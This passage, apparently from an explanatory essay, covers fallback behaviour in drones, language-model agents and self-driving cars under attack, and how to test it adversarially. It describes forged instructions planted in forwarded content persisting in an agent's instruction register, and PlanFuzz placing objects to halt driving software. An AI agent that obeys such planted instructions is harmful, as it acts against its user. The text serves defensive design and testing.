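Delays work much better against accidents than against attackers, because someone who can jam a link for one second can probably jam it for 20. A drone could instead use two delays, hovering after one second without the link, which limits what it does, and flying home only after 20. The short delay would make it hover for about 36 seconds a day.

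Limits on the fallback work even if every other defence fails, because they cap what the attacker can gain. They also leave work unfinished, and sometimes cause a machine to block the road when it could safely have moved.

With authenticated recovery, the agent resumes only when somebody proves they have the authority to restart it. The Solo's rule is close to this if its software can verify that the command comes from the pilot. The drawback is a longer interruption, and a drone that can't reach its pilot must still land before its battery runs out.

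A language-model agent's register of instructions needs similar protection. If the software records everything that looks like an instruction, a forged one will survive every compaction. The software should record instructions only from messages the user sent, even though it will then ignore some genuine requests that arrive in forwarded emails. In Chen's main tests, pinned rules prevented every violation even under attack, but Chen also reports conditions in which pinning fails.

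### What adversarial tests should measure

Ordinary testing measures how often a fallback works. In an adversarial test, testers must also measure how much time, equipment and access an attacker needs to trigger the fallback, and how many agents one attempt affects. They should list everything the agent can do after losing its leader, user or instruction that it couldn't do before, and measure the harm when the loss comes at the worst moment. They should also check whether a false signal can end the fallback, and measure how long a genuine recovery takes.

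Wan and colleagues built a program, PlanFuzz, that automates part of this for self-driving cars. It starts with rules about when a car should keep going, for example when every object is off the road. It then places objects that satisfy those rules and checks whether the car stops anyway. It scores how close the software came to stopping the car and uses that score to guide the next attempt.

The program found nine flaws in three open-source planning systems. Eight kept the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. Apollo, one of the three systems, kept the car at least 0.4 metres from any stationary object, even one outside the lane. If boxes stood just outside both edges of a 2.8-metre lane, the software would count only 2.0 metres as usable. It assumed the car was 2.11 metres wide, so it would treat the empty lane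 as blocked.

Reducing the clearance might fix this but could bring the car too close to a cyclist. Testers therefore need a second set of scenes in which the car must stop, or developers could pass the first set by making the car reckless.

Many failed random attempts would prove little, because attackers don't choose at random and they repeat whatever works. Testers should know the design in advance, change their approach after each failure, and report the easiest attack that succeeded along with the average result.
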